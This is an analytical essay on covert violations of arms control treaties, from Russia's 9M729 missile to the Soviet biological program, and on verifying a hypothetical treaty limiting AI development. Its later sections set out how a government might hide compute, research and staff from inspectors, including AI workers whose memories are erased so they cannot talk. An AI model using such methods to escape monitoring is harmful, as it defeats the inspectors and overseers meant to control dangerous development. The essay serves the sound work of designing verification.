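Russia inherited the INF Treaty and later broke it. The fullest American account, ODNI's late 2018 statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, says that Russia secretly began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

The treaty let each side test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia exploited this exception by flying the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flying the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile, land-based missile with a banned range.

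American analysts therefore had to establish that both kinds of test used the same missile, and they have never fully explained how they did it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists some of what Washington told Moscow, including the coordinates of the tests, the Russian designator for the launcher vehicle and the names of the companies involved. So much detail suggests that the United States had sources besides satellite photographs.

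The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013, perhaps eight years after development began, and declared a violation in 2014. Russian officials denied it and asked for more information, which Coats took as an attempt to learn how the Americans had found out. A meeting of the treaty's dispute commission in November 2016 made no progress. A year later, an American official publicly named the missile, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported. Russia acknowledged only then that the 9M729 existed, and it insisted that the missile's range was legal. Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile by late 2018, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

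Regime type explains this change poorly. Russia in the mid-2000s was in most respects more open than the Soviet Union of 1987, with some independent newspapers and opposition parties, yet Russia broke the treaty. The end of the treaty's inspections, on schedule in May 2001, fits the timing better. But the permanent American monitors had been at Votkinsk, and a separate organization, the Novator design bureau, developed the new missile, so keeping the monitors there might not have exposed it.

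Russia's interests had also changed. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, Russia's defense minister raised the possibility of withdrawal with his American counterpart in 2005, and Russian officials questioned the treaty again in 2007. Withdrawing openly would have freed the United States to build the missiles it banned too. Coats believed that Russia cheated to keep the United States constrained, which would explain why Russia stayed in a treaty it no longer wanted.

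### What open states have hidden

President Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins in February 1970. The CIA nevertheless kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a trace of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate investigation, only two or three CIA officers at any time had clearance for the project that produced the stock. The chemist who ran the branch responsible testified to the committee that nobody had told him to destroy it.

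The secret came out in April 1975, when a CIA officer with no direct part in the project came forward. William Colby, the agency's director, had repeatedly ordered employees to report questionable past activities. A search then turned up the toxin. The CIA informed the White House and Congress, and in September senators questioned Colby about it in public. Richard Helms, who had been director in 1970, called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*.

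The CIA had disobeyed the president. Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, said it had also breached an international commitment by keeping the toxin for five years, but that was an overstatement. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect only in March 1975 and gave members nine months to destroy their stocks, and the toxin came to light before that deadline.

The biodefense projects that *The New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001 raised a harder legal question. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had created, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

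The American government said that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. That is a good argument for the anthrax work, because the convention allows germs in types and quantities that protective purposes justify. The rule on delivery devices has no such exception and bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Critics argued that a working copy of a bomblet fits that description, whatever its builders want to learn from it. Defenders replied that the CIA had designed its copies for testing, so their purpose was not hostile.

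No international body ever ruled on whether the projects violated the convention. The bomblets are at least a doubtful case, and American officials would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia. The projects became public less than two months after Washington rejected an inspection protocol for the convention.

South Korea's experiments were smaller still. In August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. It soon added that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. South Korea's safeguards agreement required it to report both experiments, but it had reported neither. The government said it had not known about the laser work.

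| Secret | Scale | Time hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA toxin stock | About 11 grams | 5 years | A CIA officer's report, then a Senate inquiry |
| American biodefense projects | Three small projects | About 4 years at most | A newspaper |
| South Korean enrichment | About 0.2 grams of uranium | 4 years | South Korea's own disclosure |
| South Korean plutonium | Less than a gram | 22 years | South Korea's own disclosure |

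South Korea's plutonium experiment stayed secret longer than any of the six main programs. It took place under a military-backed dictatorship, but the free press and elected governments that followed failed to uncover it for more than fifteen years. South Korea disclosed the experiments only after the Additional Protocol took effect there in February 2004 and required it to declare more of its nuclear research.

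These cases show that open states also hide work that is prohibited or of doubtful legality. Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that democracies with nuclear weapons put some state activities beyond the reach of democratic processes. A few officials with security clearances can keep such activities secret for years.

Other governments may also be less willing to treat an open state's secret as a violation. The IAEA's board had referred North Korea to the Security Council, but it only expressed serious concern about South Korea. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments deciding whether to punish a violator look for signs of its intentions, such as which other nonproliferation agreements it has joined. South Korea had joined the strictest of these and disclosed the experiments itself, so leniency made sense. But if open states are treated more leniently, a count of only punished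 violations will miss more of theirs.

### Whether closed states hide better

The two groups differ most clearly in scale. Biopreparat alone employed at least 25,000 people, and Leitenberg estimates that the reserve plants could have made thousands of tons of biological agents. The open states hid a storeroom, a few experiments and some small projects. Any of the thousands of employees in a large program might talk to a reporter, but doing so is much more dangerous in a closed state.

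The Manhattan Project is an important exception. The United States employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, yet most Americans learned of the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima. However, the press had accepted wartime censorship, few people would have thought it right to expose the project, and Soviet spies had still penetrated it. An open government can apparently keep a very large secret in an emergency, when the institutions that normally scrutinize it agree not to.

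Peacetime evidence is less clear. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined American intelligence assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 and found that nearly 80 percent of those it could test were correct. Its online appendix, which compares 187 assessments by type of government, found that analysts were no more accurate about strong democracies than about other countries. Analysts were about 11 percentage points more likely to be right about strong autocracies, but that result is statistically weak and disappears when each country is compared with itself over time.

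Even the weak result may reflect easy cases. Twelve of the assessments, all correct, concerned communist countries in Eastern Europe other than Yugoslavia. Soviet control probably made those countries' nuclear intentions easy to predict. Democracies could also surprise the Americans. In January 1961 an American intelligence committee reviewed why the United States had been slow to detect Israel's nuclear weapons program.

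These assessments are useful evidence that an open society is not necessarily easy for foreign intelligence to read, although they all predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and concern what governments wanted rather than whether they had hidden plants. Inspections may help more than openness. Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what countries were actually doing, and wrote for Good Authority that estimates of nuclear programs tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter.

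### Personal dictators and Libya

Most statistical studies have found that democracies and dictatorships are about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argue that these studies lump together very different dictatorships. They single out personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates the state and neither the party nor the army can restrain him. They measure personalism with eight questions, such as whether high office depends on the leader's favor and whether he personally controls the security forces.

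Their theory is that a personal dictator has both a stronger motive to build a bomb and fewer constraints on doing so. He fears foreign intervention, but a strong army might overthrow him. A bomb program gives him military power through scientists, who are less likely to stage a coup. He can also spend heavily on it without having to win over rivals.

Way and Weeks tested this with data from 1946 to 2009, using two sets of dates for nuclear programs.

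| Measure | Personalist regimes | Other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent seeking nuclear weapons | 5.4 or 7 percent, depending on the dates used | 2.7 or 2.1 percent |
| Odds of seeking them in a given year, after adjusting for borders, military capabilities and income | About 5 or 6 times as high | Baseline |
| Risk of starting a program in a given year | About 2.5 times as high | Baseline |

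The last figure, 2.5, is the most relevant to decisions to start a program. The other two count every year of pursuit, so a slow and unsuccessful program counts for more than a quick one. But the 2.5 is uncertain because the data contain only 15 to 17 starts. If personal rule made no difference, chance would still produce results this strong about 2 to 9 percent of the time, depending on the model. The larger effect on years of pursuit remained when Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

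The study measures the pursuit of nuclear weapons rather than treaty violations, so it includes countries that had never promised not to build them. This may explain how its findings fit with Miller and Sagan's list. Democracies may pursue nuclear weapons about as often as dictatorships do, but be less likely to sign a treaty against them and then build them in secret.

Personal rule explains the violations of Saddam Hussein and the Kim family well, but it is a poor explanation for the Soviet biological program, the largest violation of all. Way and Weeks classify Stalin, but not Nikita Khrushchev, as a personal dictator, and Leonid Brezhnev, who approved the program's expansion, left most weapons decisions to the military.

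Libya shows that a personal dictator can also give up a weapons program. By one of the two sets of dates, Muammar Gaddafi's government sought nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003, and it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for most of that time. It opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. In October, Britain and the United States had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and in December Gaddafi renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors entered Libya and the United States flew out nuclear equipment. Gaddafi stayed in power, and the press was no freer than before.

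Changed incentives explain Gaddafi's decision to give up the bomb better than any change in the regime. He wanted an end to sanctions, the invasion of Iraq had shown what might happen to him, and he knew from the seized cargo that foreign intelligence had found his suppliers. Historians still argue about which mattered most. Because he faced no domestic restraint, he could pursue a bomb for decades and then drop it without persuading a parliament or a rival faction.

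After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new authorities reported chemical weapons that he had left out of his declaration. Closed government had helped him hide these weapons, even though it had not stopped him from giving up most of what he had. Syria's new authorities later reported weapons that Assad had not declared.

### How much regime type explains

Regime type seems to have a modest effect on whether a state cheats. Miller and Sagan's list is hard to dismiss, and personal rule may more than double the risk of starting a nuclear weapons program. Yet personalist regimes were not seeking the bomb in at least 93 percent of their years. Dictatorship is therefore weak evidence that a government is breaking a particular promise.

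Motive and verification explain more than closed government does about which promises a government breaks. The Soviet Union destroyed missiles as promised but kept its biological weapons, and Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs without loosening his rule. Motive probably comes first, since a government with no use for a weapon has no reason to hide one. Inspection rules then affect how risky cheating is and where a government does it, as when Iraq worked in the uninspected buildings at Tuwaitha. They can also expose violations by open states, as they did in South Korea.

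Closed government mainly affects how large a secret program can grow and how long it can last once foreigners suspect it. Even this conclusion depends on a handful of known cases, and an undiscovered program in an open state would weaken it. But no one has yet found an open state running a banned weapons program the size of Biopreparat in peacetime.

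## What a covert AI project would have to hide

No treaty limits AI development today. This section is about what a government would have to hide if it signed one and then built prohibited AI in secret.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an example agreement. The institute believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

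Their draft limits training, in which a developer creates an AI model by running huge amounts of data through computer chips. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few private individuals.

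To break these rules on a large scale, a government would need chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people. It would also produce results that others might notice.

### Chips from a few factories

Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most of those used for AI. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to cover more factories over time. Even so, they would have far fewer suppliers to check than the inspectors who looked for germ weapons in Iraq, because many companies sell fermenters.

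Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a declared data center. They could then compare the number of chips made with the number installed, much as UNSCOM checked Iraq's imports of growth medium.

Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its own, using sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. Current American export rules already require sellers to trace chips to their final users, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. Under a treaty, inspectors could also expect the buyer's government to help, unless it was hiding the chips itself.

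*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and hidden buildings may be hard to find. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Chips could also report their rough location, based on how long their signals take to reach several distant servers, but engineers would first have to make chips much harder to tamper with.

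### Power, cooling and buildings

A large data center uses a lot of electricity and needs equipment to remove the heat from its chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an estimate that the world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City. Those chips had the combined compute of 15 million H100 chips, so they drew about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent on average.

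The table applies that average to sites of different sizes. The training times are scaled from an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Electricity | Time to reach the ban | How easily others could find it, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 kilowatts | 4 months | Perhaps with great difficulty |
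| 1,000 | 670 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 6.7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
| 100,000 | 67 megawatts | 3 hours | Easily |

These figures are rough. Cooling may add to the electricity use, while newer chips do more work per watt. The times assume that all the chips work together at half their top speed, which is harder to achieve with more chips. Still, a site small enough that nobody can be sure of finding it could break the training limit in about two weeks.

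Satellites and power data would therefore work best against the largest sites. A satellite image can show cooling equipment on a roof but not what the computers below are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Its lead author, Mauricio Baker, also wrote the 2023 review of nuclear verification.

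### Checking the data centers that states declare

A government could also do forbidden work inside a declared data center, as Iraq did at its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing, but the owner would not want them to see company or military secrets.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way for two governments to check that a data center complies with a treaty while keeping its data secret. As the data center works, special hardware turns its programs and data into short codes called cryptographic commitments. A code reveals nothing about the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the data afterward. The owner later sends the data to a neutral data center that both governments built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data match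 the codes, checks the work against the treaty and reports only whether it complied.

Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared work and adding up the hours for which each chip is accounted for. If too few hours are left over for a banned training run, the data center passes. Inspectors could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips, setting the limit high enough for answering users' questions but too low for training a large model efficiently across the groups.

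Baker and colleagues combine such ideas into six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff.

They write that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. That seems optimistic for the three layers that depend on people, because they also say it is unclear how effective those three would be. A whistleblower program, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable to be the main support of an agreement. But governments could start using them quickly, while most of the technical methods do not exist yet.

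| Work | Main assumptions | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Developers can train large models across many sites, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties must cover even secret military uses | Monitoring devices for data center networks; a neutral data center |
| Baker and colleagues | The treaty covers uses of thousands of chips for months, and states try hard to hide violations | Trustworthy chip security, network devices and sensors; tamper-proof enclosures; small computing centers that all sides trust |
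| Scher and Thiergart | Leaders are strongly committed to the treaty, and the cheaters are well-funded states | Most of the technical methods, which need years of research |
| Scher and colleagues | AI progress still requires many specialized chips | Monitoring built into chips, which may take two to five years; until then, inspectors need physical access |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to build. New features inside the chips would take years, and a rival government could not easily confirm that they had no hidden purpose, because fully examining a finished advanced chip would destroy it.

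The four works broadly agree that verification is feasible, but they are not independent. Aaron Scher helped write three of them, including the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on that report and the "six layers" paper. Nobody has yet tested a complete verification system against a government trying to defeat it.

### People who could talk

Few people know how to build the most advanced AI. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. He guesses that if the best 500 stopped working, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate.

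Inspectors could interview these people regularly and check where they work. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, intelligence agencies would have a reason to look for them. The draft's supporters also want permanent auditors inside companies that used to do advanced AI research, like the government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant.

Whistleblowers would need protection and a reason to take the risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests secure and anonymous channels, asylum for the whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum would matter most to someone from a closed state, like Vladimir Pasechnik.

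A covert AI project might also have far fewer potential defectors than the Soviet program did. Biopreparat alone had several times as many employees as all the top AI companies have technical staff.

### How much compute might stay hidden

The same institute researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft treaty, adding that "nobody knows". His range is 0.07 to 3.3 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. The number should fall over time as hidden chips wear out, provided inspectors keep new ones from replacing them.

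*AI 2040* describes a different kind of agreement. The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development and watch each other's projects, but keep building data centers. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent would have been about 150,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, well within the institute researcher's range.

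In one version of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or a quarter of 1 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. At the average power use per H100-equivalent in early 2026, the project would need about 330 megawatts, roughly a fifteenth of what New York City uses. More efficient chips would lower that figure by 2029. A single site this large would far exceed the size at which Scher and colleagues consider a site hard to hide.

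The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much AI compute China could divert without the United States getting clear evidence of a violation, if China began a year before the deal. In the online discussion of *Plan A*, the project's post on further research, a reader quotes the estimate as 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total. That would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. The project's middle estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later. Its staff had differing intuitions and remain very uncertain.

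With 500,000 H100-equivalents, a covert project could seriously violate a treaty like the institute's draft. Under the table's assumptions, it would reach the banned 10^24 operations in about half an hour, and in a hundred days it could perform more than 4,000 times that number. It could also run a great many copies of any advanced model it already had.

A covert project probably could not keep up with open projects that were free to use all their resources. In the scenario, about half of the world's AI compute goes to AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a factor of about six, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 200 times less compute would be about 60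 times slower, with a range of roughly 18 to 120.

That comparison assumes the covert project does its own research. If it stole an advanced model or learned the open projects' best methods, it could skip much of the work. The AI Futures Project therefore wants lawful progress to come mainly from adding chips and only slowly from better algorithms, because a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips. The comparison also assumes the lawful projects keep advancing. Under the institute's halt they would stop, and a slow covert project could eventually overtake them.

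### Research that needs few chips

Better algorithms also weaken any limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21. Sixteen H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could perform that many in three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

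The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. This is the harder half of the problem, because much of this research needs little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett, a colleague at the institute, examined the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work that used less than eight H100-equivalents of compute. At 2025 prices, eight H100s cost about $250,000, and they draw about as much power as a few space heaters. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

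He judges AI research harder to detect than past programs to build weapons of mass destruction, because the only bulky things it needs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. The contrast is clearest with nuclear weapons and weaker with biological ones, whose research also fits in ordinary-looking laboratories. However, the Soviet army still needed large factories to turn that research into an arsenal.

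AI research may have a similar bottleneck. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and several of the most important recent innovations gave different benefits at different scales. A covert project would eventually need many more chips to find out which ideas work in large models, which would make it easier to detect. How much AI progress depends on large experiments is still disputed, and an approach very different from today's might need far less compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not withstand such a discovery.

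Scher lists 28 possible methods for enforcing limits on research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Software could scan all the code at known AI companies and alert inspectors only when it found something suspicious. He proposes that an international judge accepted by the host country issue warrants to search suspected sites. He warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for surveillance and political repression.

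Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. They would keep a list of known training methods and review the code for every sizable training run on monitored chips. A method not on the list would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Inspectors could also test new models for abilities that the declared training did not explain, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the 2024 verification paper notes that AI abilities are still outpacing the tests. Neither check can detect research that stays on hidden chips.

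Making the research illegal would stop many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Most companies and universities would probably obey the law, but it would not deter a government that had ordered the research itself.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and AI is making it worse. As long as people do much of the research, a covert project needs both experts and chips, and the experts can defect or give something away in an interview. But AI is taking over more of the work, and Scher expects it to do a large share, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A covert project could then need only chips, leaving inspectors hardly anyone to interview.

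## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

In the six historical cases, outsiders typically took about nine years to prove a violation. With nuclear weapons, late discovery was often good enough. According to Baker's review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, every weapons program that the IAEA's older safeguards missed was either discovered by other countries or abandoned by its own government before it produced a bomb. A covert AI project might finish much sooner than a nuclear weapons program.

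### How long a project has to stay hidden

The longer a project runs, the less likely it is to stay hidden. In a simple model, outsiders have the same chance, p, of detecting it each year, so the chance that it is still hidden after t years is (1 − p)^t. If p is 15 percent, that chance is 72 percent after two years and 20 percent after ten.

| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after six months | After two years | After five years | After ten years |
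|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 30 percent | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 50 percent | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 90 percent | 0.32 | 0.01 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The 15 percent is an illustration, not an estimate. It implies a median lag of a little over four years before detection, which falls between the historical medians of three years to suspicion and nine to proof. The real chance of detection would also vary over time, and might be highest at the start, while the government was diverting chips. In their model of secret nuclear programs, Allison and Herzog let this chance change as technology improves both hiding and searching.

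Even if outsiders had a 90 percent chance of detecting a project each year, nearly a third of six-month projects would finish unnoticed. Finding them afterward might not help much. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, writes that catching a banned training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". UN inspectors could demolish Iraq's germ weapons plant, but a finished AI model is a set of files that its owners can copy and hide elsewhere.

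Whether a covert AI project could finish quickly is disputed. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project with 200 times less compute than its open rivals would be at least 18 times slower. If the open projects needed a year to reach a goal, the covert one would need at least 18 years. If it had a 15 percent chance of being detected each year, its chance of staying hidden for 18 years would be about 5 percent. A stolen model could remove most of that delay.

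A government could also cheat suddenly, using chips it had already declared. Iraq tried the nuclear equivalent in 1990, when it ordered scientists to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb within six months. The AI Futures Project's plan may make this kind of cheating more dangerous, because it holds back algorithms while data centers keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that if such a deal collapsed in 2033, the extra chips would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, and if the deal collapsed in 2040, it might take a day. Inspectors who needed several days to notice the cheating could be too late.

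Forethought, a research group, leans toward limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly, to preserve warning time. The ABM Treaty limited large radars for a similar reason. But Forethought concedes that better algorithms are likely to leak to covert projects, whereas chips can't. Limiting chips therefore gives more warning of a sudden breach at declared sites but makes it easier for a hidden project to catch up.

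### Fewer people who could talk

Biopreparat had at least 25,000 employees, but most of them could not have exposed it because they did not officially know its purpose. At its virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 people were cleared to know. If that share was typical, about 180 people in Biopreparat knew. It took fourteen and a half years for one of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, to defect. At the same rate, a project with 500 fully informed people would have one defector about every five years, and a project with 50 would have one about every fifty years. A single defection is very little to base a rate on, but the number of people who understand a secret clearly matters more than the total number of employees.

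AI could make the number of people who know about a covert program very small. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a handful of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. Managers could record everything these workers did and erase their memories, and the workers could not go home and talk. The essay argues that many autocracies would like to control human staff this tightly, but that doing so is expensive and makes people less productive. Scher points out that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when the researchers are AI systems. This could help inspectors, but only at sites they knew about.

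Fear of the technology might make the remaining people more willing to speak out. An AI researcher who thinks the project could kill everyone, including his own family, has a stronger reason to expose it than a Soviet scientist who believed that germ weapons protected his country. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many potential spies in the field are conflicted about their work, and that to some, national rivalry seems trivial beside the risk of extinction, but doesn't estimate how many feel this way. But the most frightened researchers may refuse to join a secret project, which would leave it with people who worry less.

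Spies would find it harder to meet these sources. Mulligan expects AI to search camera footage and travel records for signs of espionage, a job for which security services once needed large teams. The fabricator Curveball misled American intelligence about Iraq without AI, and AI will help others like him invent plausible stories and forge documents to support them.

People might not believe an honest whistleblower either. Pasechnik could describe particular laboratories, which inspectors later visited, but a researcher who said that a secret AI was doing the work of a whole laboratory might sound like yet another person exaggerating what AI can do.

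### Secrecy in AI companies

Companies in open states also keep capable AI from the public. The American company OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023. In 2026 its rival Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general use.

Companies have been slow to disclose incidents too. A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and the public learned of it only from press reports in July 2024.

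None of this broke an arms control treaty, and a company may have good reason to withhold a model that criminals could misuse. But a delay of about seven months, like the one before OpenAI announced GPT-4, would hardly have mattered in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, yet it would outlast a six-month project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several motives for hiding rapid progress, including fear that the government would slow the company down or take it over. It still calls a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, partly because companies can raise money more easily if they work in public.

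A reporter or a congressional committee might eventually expose a secret American project, but China could hardly rely on that, so a treaty would need inspectors in open states as well as closed ones.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections thorough enough to reassure one government may reveal more than the other is willing to show. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason governments seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so.

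In one model of arms control, a state might secretly arm while another monitors it. The monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. An inspection agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

The minimum amount of inspection a deal needs rises when a state could arm quickly or gain a large advantage by arming, and AI might allow both. The maximum a state will accept falls when it keeps other secrets near the restricted activity. Closed states have more to lose from inspection, because visitors may learn things that the government hides even from its own citizens. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however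 tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA placed people in inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. They conclude that without this conflict Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and avoided the 2003 war. That goes too far, because Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and the United States invaded anyway. But the danger to Saddam helps explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed its weapons.

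The conflict could be severe for AI, because the same data center may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Daley argued in August 2026 that better AI analysis could make it worse. A rival might use a series of simple compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or records of broken chips to learn how reliable a country's computers are. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems could extract from data that inspectors store today.

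Daley expects these fears to grow in a cycle. The inspected government would hand over less data, which would leave its rival less certain that it was complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country would use that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which would make the inspected government more afraid of spying. Something similar happened in 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

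Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be for AI. Better analysis can also make agreement easier. Coe and Vaynman found that American and Soviet talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites could by then check compliance from outside. AI that mainly improved the analysis of satellite images and trade records would reduce the need for inspectors. Daley's concern applies more to AI that helps governments learn secrets from inspections.

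Engineers can also build monitoring systems that disclose less. For the INF Treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. The proposed neutral data center for checking AI work would use the same principle. Daley wants the inspected government to be able to confirm what monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley notes that this is far from protecting a whole treaty against a hostile state. No device can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

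### Whether cheating would pay

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects fear to overcome these objections to inspection. It thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept invasive checks and spend billions of dollars improving them. They would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused, which the institute calls "verification at gunpoint".

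The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the poor odds of success. In its scenario, a covert project has to both stay undetected and advance fast enough to matter. It puts the chance of achieving both below 10 percent and concludes that such a project would not be worth starting.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the odds alone. A 10 percent chance is worth taking if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. A government that expected lasting dominance from success and only a few years of sanctions from failure might well decide to cheat.

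Critics add that fear may lower the limit governments agree on without removing the temptation to exceed it, since either side could gain power by building AI slightly more capable than its rival's. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could benefit even if its covert project failed, because the treaty would have slowed the United States in the meantime. This gives China a good reason to sign, but also something to lose if the United States catches it cheating and leaves the treaty.

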